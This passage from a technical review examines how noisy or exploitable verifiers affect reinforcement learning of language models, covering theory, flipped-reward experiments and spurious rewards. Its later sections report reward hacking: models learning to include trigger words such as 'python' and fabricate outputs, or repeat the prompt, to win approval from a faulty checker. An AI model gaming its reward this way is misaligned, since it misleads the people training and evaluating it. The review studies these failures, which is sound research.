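dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

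where t counts updates and η is the learning rate. To get there, they describe the model's preference between good and bad answers by a single number, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). The average update changes the log-odds by p(1 − p) times the gap. This factor is small when nearly all answers are of one kind, since there is then little to compare. A second factor of p(1 − p) converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability, and it is small for the same values of p, because a model that is almost certain barely moves.

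In the example, p²(1 − p)² is 0.0625. The share of bad answers therefore falls by 0.063η per update, compared with 0.125η under a perfect verifier, so the model learns about half as fast.

Everything in the equation except J is positive when p lies between 0 and 1, so J alone determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns.
- If J is 0, p has no tendency to move either way.
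- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the model gets worse.

A model trained at J = 0 can still change. The equation describes the average update, but a real group has only a handful of answers, and which of them the verifier accepts is random. Rad and colleagues compare the resulting changes to genetic drift, in which a gene becomes common by luck. These random changes are smaller when groups are larger.

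The full theory also covers questions with several right and several wrong approaches, which the paper calls modes. J has the same effect on the direction of learning in these cases. The model samples common modes more often, so updates affect them more than rare ones. When J is positive, the most common correct mode grows at the expense of the other correct ones, while the wrong modes become more equal as they shrink. Wrong answers disappear more slowly when they are spread over many modes. When J is negative, the pattern reverses and a single wrong mode eventually takes over.

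### How long the delay lasts

According to the equation, p approaches zero for any J above zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that more computing can make up for noise, and that at J = 0.5 a model needs roughly twice as many updates to follow the same path. That estimate is accurate in the middle of training, when good and bad answers are about equally common, but later the model can need far more than twice as many.

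The following figures give the time needed, in units of 1/η, for a perfect verifier and for three verifiers with J = 0.5. They come from solving the equation for a question on which half of the answers are initially bad.

| Share of bad answers falls to | Perfect verifier | Accepts 50% of bad, rejects no good | Accepts 30% of bad, rejects 20% of good | Accepts no bad, rejects 50% of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
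| 10% | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12 | 13 |
| 1% | 20 | 29 | 90 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 63 | 90 | 815 | 1,012 |

The verifier from the earlier example takes a little over twice as long as a perfect one to bring bad answers down to 10%, but about 13 times as long to reach 0.1%.

The division by the standard deviation causes this. Under a perfect verifier, the last few bad answers are the only ones it rejects, and GRPO magnifies rare rejections. A verifier that also rejects good answers keeps producing rejections after the bad answers have almost gone, so the standard deviation stays large and the magnification never comes. Rad and colleagues give the late rates as

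perfect verifier: p ≈ 4 / (η²t²)
with false negatives: p ≈ σ₀ / (ηJt),

where σ₀ = √(false negative rate × (1 − false negative rate)). Ten times as many updates reduce the error a hundredfold in the first case and only tenfold in the second. If the verifier makes false positives but no false negatives, the error still falls as 1/t², and the late delay is a factor of 1/√J, about 1.4 in the table.

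Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that the learning signal is then multiplied by exactly J. This slows learning by a factor of 1/J throughout training, though even with a perfect verifier, learning no longer reaches the 1/t² rate.

While most answers are still bad, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Going from 90% bad answers to 50% takes 8.2 units if the verifier's only mistake is to reject half of the good answers, and 12.8 if its only mistake is to accept half of the bad ones. When a verifier never accepts a bad answer, the few acceptances on a hard question all go to good answers, and GRPO magnifies their effect. If it does accept bad answers, the good ones may be only a small share of what it accepts. The equation is symmetrical, so for a given J, a designer should worry more about false positives on questions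 the model usually gets wrong and more about false negatives on those it usually gets right.

### Questions the model never gets right

At p = 1, the equation gives no movement for any value of J, because training can't reinforce an answer the model never produces. Rad and colleagues take this as a limit on what such training can teach.

A noisy verifier can hide the problem. If all eight answers are bad, a perfect verifier rejects them all and the group has no effect. A verifier that accepts 30% of bad answers at random will give such a group mixed verdicts 94% of the time. GRPO then raises the probability of the accepted answers relative to the rejected ones, even though all are bad. These updates cancel on average, but they look like learning in the training log.

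The equation treats every question separately. A real model may learn a method on one question and apply it to another, which could let it answer a question it previously could not.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Many GRPO set-ups include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With a penalty of strength β, the simplest form of the equation in the paper's later sections becomes

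dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)² − β p(1 − p)[L(p) − L(p₀)],

where L(p) is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) and p₀ is the starting model's share of bad answers. The second term pulls p back towards p₀, and the pull strengthens with distance. Training settles where the two terms balance, and Rad and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such point.

Where the model ends up depends on J. If J is above zero, the model ends up better than it started but still gives some bad answers. If J is zero, it returns to its starting point. If J is below zero, it ends up worse than it started, though even a weak penalty prevents total collapse. So with a KL penalty, noise affects the outcome, and longer training won't undo that effect.

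El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result by extending a formula that Mroueh had derived for perfect verifiers. They assume that each round of training finds the best policy for the current advantages and penalty. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the odds of a good answer then settle at

starting odds × exp(J/(βσ)).

They prove that random errors always lower the final success rate compared with a perfect verifier, provided J is above zero. The proof doesn't give the size of the loss, but iterating the formula does. The table assumes a model that initially gets half its answers right and a verifier that accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones.

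| Penalty β | Final success, perfect verifier | Final success, J = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 63% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The verifier's errors do a lot of harm when the penalty is strong and almost none when it is weak. However, the idealised formula assumes that training runs until it settles, and a weak penalty doesn't remove the long delays described above.

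### The code-generation test

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They ran each program on a set of tests, treated the result as the truth, then flipped it at random with chosen probabilities. Training covered 10,239 problems in 1,410 updates, with eight programs per group and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times and measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

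| Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory. The model improved at every positive J, hardly changed at J = 0 and got worse at J = −0.1.

The model declined much faster than the equation predicts. At J = −0.1 and with 87% of answers bad, it should move in the wrong direction at about 7% of the clean speed. It should therefore have lost roughly half a point over a run in which clean training gains 8, but it lost nearly everything. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer answers, and that the software cuts these off at 4,000 tokens and gives them zero reward, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. This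 may be part of the explanation, although automatic rejection should also discourage long answers. A designer shouldn't rely on the equation's prediction that a slightly negative J does slow damage.

The two settings with J = 0.3 differed by 1.4 points, and false positives did more harm. The model's state early in training explains this better than the late rates of 1/t² and 1/t that Rad and colleagues cite, because those rates favour the verifier that makes only false positives. With 87% of answers bad, the equation predicts 52% of the clean speed when the verifier makes only false negatives and 23% when it makes only false positives. The observed gains were 40% and about 23% of the clean gain. The match is partly luck, since the 87% is an average over easy and hard problems, and at J = 0.7 the equation predicts about half the clean speed while the model made almost three quarters of the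 clean gain. In a separate experiment on mathematics, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also reports a larger loss from 10% false positives than from 10% false negatives.

These runs can't show whether noise leaves the final outcome unchanged, because Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through the problems. They take no position on where the curves would have ended. After the same number of updates, noisier verifiers had produced worse models, which is the result that matters to a designer with a fixed budget.

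### Errors that differ from one answer to another

These results all assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. The false positive rate cancels because every bad answer has the same average verdict. If some bad answers get past the verifier more often than others, the subtraction can't remove the difference.

Suppose 50% of a model's answers are good, 40% are ordinary bad answers, and 10% are special bad answers, perhaps with a phrase that makes the verifier more likely to accept them. The verifier accepts 80% of the good answers, 15% of the ordinary bad ones and 90% of the special ones. The false positive rate over all bad answers is 30%, so J is 0.5, as in the first example. The average verdict is again 0.55. Subtracting it leaves an average of +0.25 for good answers, −0.40 for ordinary bad ones and +0.35 for special ones. GRPO therefore reinforces each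 special bad answer more than each good one, on average, even though J is well above zero. For this reason, Egashira and colleagues consider J a poor predictor of training when errors are systematic.

Error rates can also differ between questions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have a misprint in the answer key and the verifier is otherwise perfect. Its J over the whole set is about 0.95. But on each of the 50 questions it rejects every right answer and accepts only the misprinted one, so J is below zero there if the model ever gives that answer. A verifier that randomly rejects 5% of good answers on every question has the same overall J but would only slow the model's learning. El Mansouri and colleagues allow error rates to vary between questions, but they guarantee improvement on a question only if J is positive there.

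Real errors seem to cluster by question. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on answers to the same question, so eight verdicts on those answers carry about as much information about errors as 1.7 independent verdicts would. The clustering was strong for answers containing square roots and close to zero for answers with units. Xin cautions that part of the clustering may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than a shared format. Either way, it suggests that a single J for a whole set of questions can hide large differences between them.

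Another objection, from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), is that practical verifiers usually follow fixed rules and do not flip verdicts at random. A fixed rule can still resemble random noise if its mistakes are scattered over answers with nothing in common. But when a test suite omits empty inputs, its mistakes follow a pattern, and a model can keep writing programs that crash on an empty list without losing reward. The theory predicts that wrong answers die out when J is positive, but in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training with incomplete test suites, wrongly accepted programs kept a steady share in two of three model families.

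## How much random error have language models tolerated in experiments?

When experimenters reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, some language models still learned almost as much as they would have from correct verdicts. In other experiments, milder errors reduced accuracy by more than ten points. J was above zero in all these cases, so the theory predicts slower learning, but it does not predict that the losses in accuracy would differ so much. The studies used different models and training methods. In some, one random draw changed the verdicts on all answers to a question, while in others each answer had its own draw.

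### Reversing every verdict on a question

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, used PPO without a KL penalty to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem, and a rule-based checker scored each answer 1 or 0. The researchers then flipped all four scores for a problem at once, with a probability they chose.

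With correct verdicts, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions, where J is 0.2, it still peaked at 72.02%. At 50%, the verdicts carried no information about correctness, and training collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B tolerated noise about as well. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from correct verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed with reversed verdicts on 30% of the questions, although J is still 0.4 at that rate.

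Lv and colleagues show results for the first 150 updates, by which time the scores had levelled off. Each update used 128 problems, so those updates covered at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, and few if any came up twice. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a problem gets the same wrong verdict on every pass through the data.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar experiment on programming. Qwen3 8B wrote 16 programs for each of 374 short Python problems, and each program's reward was the share of three tests that it passed. Each problem came up about 33 times in 260 updates. Each time, with a chosen probability, the researchers swapped passes and fails for all 16 programs. They then measured the share of tests that the model's programs passed on 90 other problems, using correct results.

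| Chance of reversal | Peak score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | – |
| 10% | 89.4% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 89.6% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 88.0% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 81.7% | 8.3 |
| 50% | 59.9% | 30.1 |

Each row averages four to six runs. Peak scores overstate performance because they are the highest of many evaluations, and so partly reflect luck. A designer with only a faulty verifier also couldn't tell which version of the model to keep. But the result holds at two fixed steps late in training, where the average drop in score was under 1 point for error rates up to 20% and 2.0 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these drops. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

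The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B on 250 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Accuracy on other GPQA questions peaked at 60.0% with correct verdicts and 60.3% with a 30% chance of reversal. But the untrained model already scored 54.0%, and they ran each setting only once, so this test could hardly have detected a loss of a few points.

### Reversing verdicts on single answers

Plesner and colleagues also compared four kinds of error, all at a rate of 10%. The table gives peak scores over the first 260 updates for Qwen3 8B and for GLM4 9B, a model from another developer.

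| What one random draw reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All tests for all programs | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test for all programs | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All tests for one program | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| One test for one program | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Errors shared by all 16 programs lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while errors that affected programs separately lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but in both models each kind of shared error lowered performance less than either kind of separate error.

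The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right. If the verifier reverses all the verdicts together, every answer still gets the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. If it reverses each verdict separately with a 10% chance, at least one right answer loses its reward 81% of the time. If exactly one does, its advantage is −3.87, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. These pushes cancel on average, but they make training more erratic, and they become more common as the model improves.

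Separate errors also weaken the useful signal more than reversing the whole group does. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers are right. A 10% chance of reversing the whole group leaves 80% of the average push towards right answers, because all the advantages are reversed one time in ten. With separate errors, the extra rejections raise the standard deviation, and about 54% of the push remains, according to the equation from the previous section.

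Lv and colleagues assumed the opposite, that independent errors would only slow learning and have little effect on the final result. They did not test this, but it may be reasonable for PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group, so four independent errors partly cancel in a way that four identical ones don't. None of these studies compared the two kinds of error under PPO.

El Mansouri and colleagues reversed verdicts on single answers and reported much larger losses. They mostly used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and tested on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The false negative rate was always 10 percentage points higher than the false positive rate, so at J = 0.7 the verifier accepted 10% of bad answers and rejected 20% of good ones. The table shows the points lost after ten passes through the training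 data, without the paper's noise correction.

| Model and test | Clean score | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 5.6 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | – | 9.2 | – | 14.7 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | – | 1.8 | – | 0.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | – | 12.8 | – | 27.4 | – |

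The losses range from 0.2 to 30.7 points. On GSM8K they grow steadily as J falls. On MATH they depend more on the model than on J, and Llama-3.2-3B scored slightly better with more noise. All runs used the same random seed, so chance could account for some of these differences.

### Verdicts from language models

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a large judge, Qwen3 30B, peaked at 87.1%. Training with the much smaller Qwen3 4B peaked at 70.4% after about 40 updates and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of good programs, but the smaller one accepted more bad programs.

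This comparison, with one run per judge, shows that the choice of judge can matter a great deal. But the judges differed in the pattern of their mistakes as well as the number, so the comparison doesn't measure tolerance of random error. Lv and colleagues had a similar problem when they used three reward models, which agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended questions. When GPT-4o compared the resulting answers, training with the best reward model beat training with the middle one by a net 4% of comparisons and training with the worst by a net 25%. But the worst reward model also gave scores that were closer together, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the closer scores from the effect of its errors.

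### Why the losses differ so much

The three studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Lv and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues | El Mansouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors strike | Whole questions | Whole questions, answers or tests | Single answers |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO | Mostly Dr. GRPO |
| Answers per question | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| KL penalty | None | None | 0.01 |
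| Limit on each update | Standard for PPO | Yes | None |
| Parameters | 3 to 8 billion | 4 to 9 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Main score | Peak | Peak and late average | Final |

Only the effect of where the errors occur has been tested directly, in the comparison by Plesner and colleagues. That effect explains a loss of a few points at a 10% error rate, but not a loss of 27 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues stress that a KL penalty lowers the final success rate in theory, but their penalty looks too weak to explain their losses. Without the division by the standard deviation, their formula multiplies the starting odds of a good answer by exp(J/β). With J = 0.1 and β = 0.01, that factor is about 22,000, so even a question with a 1% success rate would end up above 99%. The formula is idealised, so only a run without the penalty could show whether the penalty caused the losses.

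The limit on the size of each update, known as clipping, has a partial test. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 50 updates with noisy verdicts and different limits:

| Limit on each update | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 47.0% | 41.8% |
| Standard for PPO | 57.0% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| Tight | 50.3% | 43.6% | 34.4% |

The standard limit raised accuracy by about six points at all three noise levels. The test included no run with correct verdicts, so it can't show whether the limit protects against noise or improves training regardless of noise. The similar gains fit a general improvement slightly better, because protection against noise should help more when there is more noise.

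Training length probably matters too. Under Dr. GRPO, noise multiplies the learning signal by J, so ten passes at J = 0.1 are equivalent to about one clean pass. This could explain much of the 31-point loss for Llama-3.2-1B. It is less convincing for Qwen3-4B, which lost 12.8 points at J = 0.7, where ten passes are equivalent to seven clean ones. Longer runs would show whether the models trained with noise were still catching up.

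Lv and colleagues think that a model needs strong reasoning ability to tolerate noise. Their comparison of Qwen and Llama supports this, but in the runs by El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B tolerated noise far better than the larger Qwen3-4B, so a model's brand is a poor guide to its tolerance. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) provides better evidence because it changed a model's training before RL. After further pretraining on mathematical text, Llama responded to RL much as Qwen did.

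### Does more computing close the gap?

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tests whether more computation can compensate for a faulty verifier. The experimenters trained two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, on GSM8K with GRPO. They added controlled false positives and false negatives and increased the number of answers the models wrote to each question. The accuracy gap between clean and noisy training persisted, and each increase in computation helped much less than the one before.

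This result counts against using larger groups of answers to solve the problem. It doesn't fully test Rad and colleagues' prediction that noise affects the speed of learning but not the outcome. Their equation measures time in updates. More answers per question make each update less random but no larger on average, so a noisy model should still be behind after the same number of updates. A full test would also continue the noisy runs until their scores stopped rising.

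The experimenters found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives, the reverse of what Rad and colleagues found in code generation. The two results may be compatible, because in the equation the more harmful kind of error depends on how often the model is right. False positives do more harm when the model usually fails, as the code model did, while the school-level questions in GSM8K are much easier. Sorting the questions by the model's initial success rate would be a simple way to test this explanation.

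### Scores that rise without informative approval

Part of a model's gain during noisy training may come from learning to present answers in the required form, so a high final score doesn't show how much the model learned from the verdicts. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the checker read only the answer inside a marked box, and the starting score of 5% probably reflects many answers that it could not find.

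In the programming experiment, Plesner and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.25 when a program was outside a marked code block, and they never reversed this penalty. When each test result had a 50% chance of being reversed, the results carried essentially no information about correctness, but the model still learned from the penalty to format its programs. Its score rose from 48.7% to a peak of 59.9%.

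In another set of runs from the same paper, the researchers made two separate draws for each problem. One could turn every pass into a fail, and the other could turn every fail into a pass. If only one of these happened, all the test results for that problem became identical, and only the penalty distinguished the programs. When each had a 50% chance of happening, J was again zero, yet the score peaked at 78.1%, a gain of 29 points, compared with 41 from correct results. This figure comes from only one random seed, but it shows that a large gain can come from something other than the verdicts under study.

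Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored the answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B credit for phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to", and penalized repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, less than two points below the run with 40% of verdicts reversed. It later declined because the model kept re-examining finished solutions until it ran out of space.

They conclude that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. The phrase experiment supports the idea that the model already knew how to solve many of the problems. The result at 40% error doesn't need this explanation, since right answers still earned more than wrong ones on average. Training collapsed at 50%, so not just any reward would have worked. But the phrase experiment means that most of the 67-point rise at 40% could have occurred even if no answers had been checked.

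The most surprising gains came from rewards unrelated to the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a random reward for each answer. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families barely improved. J is zero for a random reward, so the equation predicts only random drift. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

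### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much one round of updates can change a word's probability. The usual setting caps an increase at about a fifth of the current value, so a word at 50% can gain ten percentage points, while a word at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but the cap means that training strengthens the model's existing tendencies more than it encourages new ones. If those tendencies are good, accuracy could rise.

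*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether random rewards need clipping to improve accuracy by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with and without it. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it, which is strong evidence that clipping is not necessary for the gains. Clipping made the model's answers less varied, but without clipping they became more varied as accuracy improved, so greater confidence in existing habits can't be the whole explanation for the gains.

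They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This ratio is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, while even a small bias can build up over many updates.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Random rewards might then help the model recall memorised answers without improving its reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compares MATH-500 with RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on the new problems, but random and inverted rewards did not. The paper combines this explanation with the first one by suggesting that clipping triggers the recall.

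*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the model that appear to switch it from reasoning to recall. But the analysis counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes that the improvement came from memory, which is the point in dispute.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain the gains, because they also found one outside the Qwen-Math family, in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. It also improved with clipping. However, they also note that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500. The effect therefore isn't limited to Qwen-Math, but contamination could still be the cause.

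### Model strength

Chen and colleagues prefer the explanation that random rewards help models that are already strong on the task. Besides the distilled Llama model, they point to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not make similar gains although it may also have been trained on the benchmark. When they switched to harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B still made early gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also suggests that the fit between model and task matters. In its experiments, spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task.

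Their theory is less persuasive than this pattern. For a group of G answers of which n are right, they calculate how much advantage the right answers lose, in total, when random rewards replace correct ones. The expected loss is

n(G − n) / G.

With G = 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why stronger models benefit. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 answers are right, so on this measure a very weak model should do as well as a very strong one. The right answers' total advantage under correct rewards is also n(G − n)/G, so random rewards remove all of it on average, whatever n is. The calculation can explain why some models fluctuate less, but not why their accuracy rises.

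Strength and contamination are also hard to separate, since a model trained on more mathematics will usually be better at it, and its training data is more likely to include the benchmark. The gains from random rewards may also be smaller than the first reports suggested. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and others, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to training heuristics and faults in the evaluation.

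### Controls for a convincing test

An experimenter who wants to show that random rewards improve reasoning should first rule out memorization, by testing the model on newly generated problems or on problems published after its training data. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) combined this control with a test of clipping. It rewarded answers for their format and length without checking whether they were correct, and evaluated the model on problem sets released in 2025. In a separate run with clipping switched off, the model still improved. The reward was not random, so the result doesn't settle the dispute over random rewards, but the same two controls would work for a random reward.

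The test should also include a run that rewards only the required format, and it should count answers that the checker can't find or that stop at the length limit. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, had a limit of 8,192 tokens in training, and a model that writes long solutions might score higher simply because it finishes more of them within the limit.

Experimenters could separate the effect of model strength from memorization of the benchmark by giving some copies of one base model further mathematical pretraining that excludes the benchmark, then training all the copies on the same random rewards. They would need to run each setting several times and compare scores at a point chosen in advance, because random rewards make the model drift and the best of many scores will tend to look like progress.

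Studies of noisy but informative verdicts need a comparison run at J = 0, where the verdicts carry no information and everything else is unchanged. Plesner and colleagues provide one by reversing each test result with 50% probability. In their experiment, training on correct test results scored 30 points higher than training on uninformative ones, and a 30% chance of reversal lost only about 2 of those points. Experimenters must also check that the intended errors are present in the data. Bridgewater (2026) reports that a set of training answers that had seemed to do little harm, despite supposedly being 100% wrong, contained many correct ones.

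## Which errors does a language model learn to exploit?

To compare random errors with ones that a model can learn to trigger, Egashira and colleagues added both kinds to an arithmetic checker, where they could always tell which answers were right. The random errors lowered their models' accuracy by 0.3 to 13.5 points, while accepting every answer that contained a certain word lowered it to almost zero.

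### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Training ran for 500 updates with a variant of GRPO, without repeating a question. They set the difficulty so that a model got about one answer in five right before training and about nine in ten after training with a correct verifier. They then tested each trained model on 500 new questions.

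| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a certain bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

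The two words had such different effects because they normally appear in different kinds of answer. "Certainly" opens an ordinary worked solution, so a model that learned to start with it still did the sum, usually correctly. "Python" introduces code, so the model learned to write a short program and make up its output, because it couldn't run the program. In one example it gave −33.054 for a sum that comes to 79.637.

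Accepting any answer that began with "Certainly" did harm by ending learning early. Once the model began every answer with the word, the verifier accepted them all, every advantage in a group was zero, and accuracy stayed roughly where it was. The 10% tolerance had a similar effect. By about the fiftieth update, the model had learned to get close to the right answer, so the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer and being exact earned little extra reward.

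The same pattern appeared in repeats with three random seeds, under two other training algorithms and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but not in every model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the verifier were perfect. It did worse than the other models with "Certainly", probably because it could already solve many of the problems without that opening, so the word was no sign of a good answer.

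### Frequency and conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues relate the outcome to two quantities that they measure on the untrained model. One is the trigger's frequency, the share of answers in which it appears. The other is its conditional advantage, which shows whether those answers tend to be better or worse than the rest:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the sampled answers y that contain trigger t,

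where A*(y) is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answer y. Suppose that two of eight answers are right, so that the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. A trigger that appears in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.58. If it appears only in wrong answers, the figure is −0.58.

To test these measures, the researchers took three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. They describe four of the runs in detail:

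| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rare, because the model learned them along with correct solutions, and accuracy then levelled off. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage spread only if they were common at the start. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt's instructions, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less than half as common as "Reason step by" at the start, and the model stopped using it as it learned to calculate.

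Gupta and Joshi summarise the predictor as the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. This product doesn't rank these four runs correctly. From top to bottom it is 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, but the third run had the best result. The original analysis plots the two quantities separately, which works better because the sign of the advantage separates plateaus from collapses, and the frequency determines whether a harmful trigger spreads. Four runs are too few to show where the threshold lies. A designer could also use the method only on a trigger they already suspected, and would need a trusted verifier to calculate the true advantages.

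J does not predict the collapse. The untrained OLMo model got 16.2% of its answers right. Even if every answer containing "reason step by" was wrong, the faulty rule accepted at most about 15% of wrong answers at first, so J was at least 0.85. The model trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random reached 87.4%, although that verifier's J was only 0.5.

### Errors that fire only some of the time

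The researchers also made the word triggers unreliable. When "python" led to acceptance only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The Qwen model began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 updates.

A likely reason, though the experiment didn't test it, is that honest attempts can come to earn more approval than the half-working trigger. At first an honest attempt at the sum succeeds about 20% of the time, so writing code, which wins approval half the time, earns more. But the model can improve at arithmetic, and once honest attempts succeed more than half the time, code earns less than the average answer and training discourages it. If the trigger works 80% of the time, honest attempts have to succeed more than 80% of the time before this happens.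 If it always works, they can at best match it. Gupta and Joshi attribute the failure to exploit the half-working trigger to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses only the true verdicts, so it is the same however often the trigger works.

A model may also be unable to produce a trigger reliably. In another variant, the verifier accepted any answer whose length was within a certain range. The false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and the errors only delayed training. Models hit wider ranges more easily, and also ranges near 300 tokens, the average length they reached anyway when trained on correct verdicts.

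### How an accurate verifier becomes misleading

The initial J can be very misleading. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers, every wrong answer that has a certain rare feature, and no other wrong answers. At first, the model gets half its answers right, and 1% of its wrong answers have the feature. The false positive rate is then 1%, the false negative rate is 10%, and J is 0.89, about the same as for the rule-based answer checker in the first section.

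Policy-gradient training moves each kind of answer in proportion to how common it already is. In the simplest form, the share pᵢ of answers of kind i changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(aᵢ − ā),

where aᵢ is the verifier's acceptance rate for that kind and ā is the average over all the model's answers. Rad and colleagues derive an equation of this form for a version of GRPO that penalises each step away from the current policy. They compare it to natural selection, in which types fitter than the average become more common. Their results on noise assume that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance, so applying the equation to an exploitable feature is an inference. It gives the following course of training, with time in arbitrary units:

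| Time | Right answers | Wrong answers that have the feature | J | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.89 | 46% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% | 0.30 | 89% |
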